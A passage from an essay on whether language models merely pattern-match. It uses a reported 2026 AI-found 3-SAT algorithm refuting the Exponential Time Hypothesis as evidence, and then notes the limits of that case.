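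The pattern-matching objection is much weaker against a result that nobody had found before. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition has three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps, about 10^30 for 100 variables. Faster methods existed, but their running time still grew exponentially, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis this was unavoidable. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where the notation means that the exponent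 grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input.

This case refutes the strong version of the pattern-matching claim, that a language model can only reproduce or reshuffle answers already in its training text, because the answer was not in that text. The model may well have combined known techniques in a new way, as a defender of the claim could argue, but so do most human mathematicians, and nobody takes that as proof that they don't understand their work. The philosophers' complaint about justification also fails here, because a proof is a justification that anyone with the training can check.

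This case is narrow, though. 3-SAT is a problem about formulas, so solving it requires no knowledge of glasses, floors or voters, and the proof would be just as good if the model that found it experienced nothing. One model's success also doesn't show that other models are reliable, such as the one that misled Søren Hauberg about matrix exponentials.
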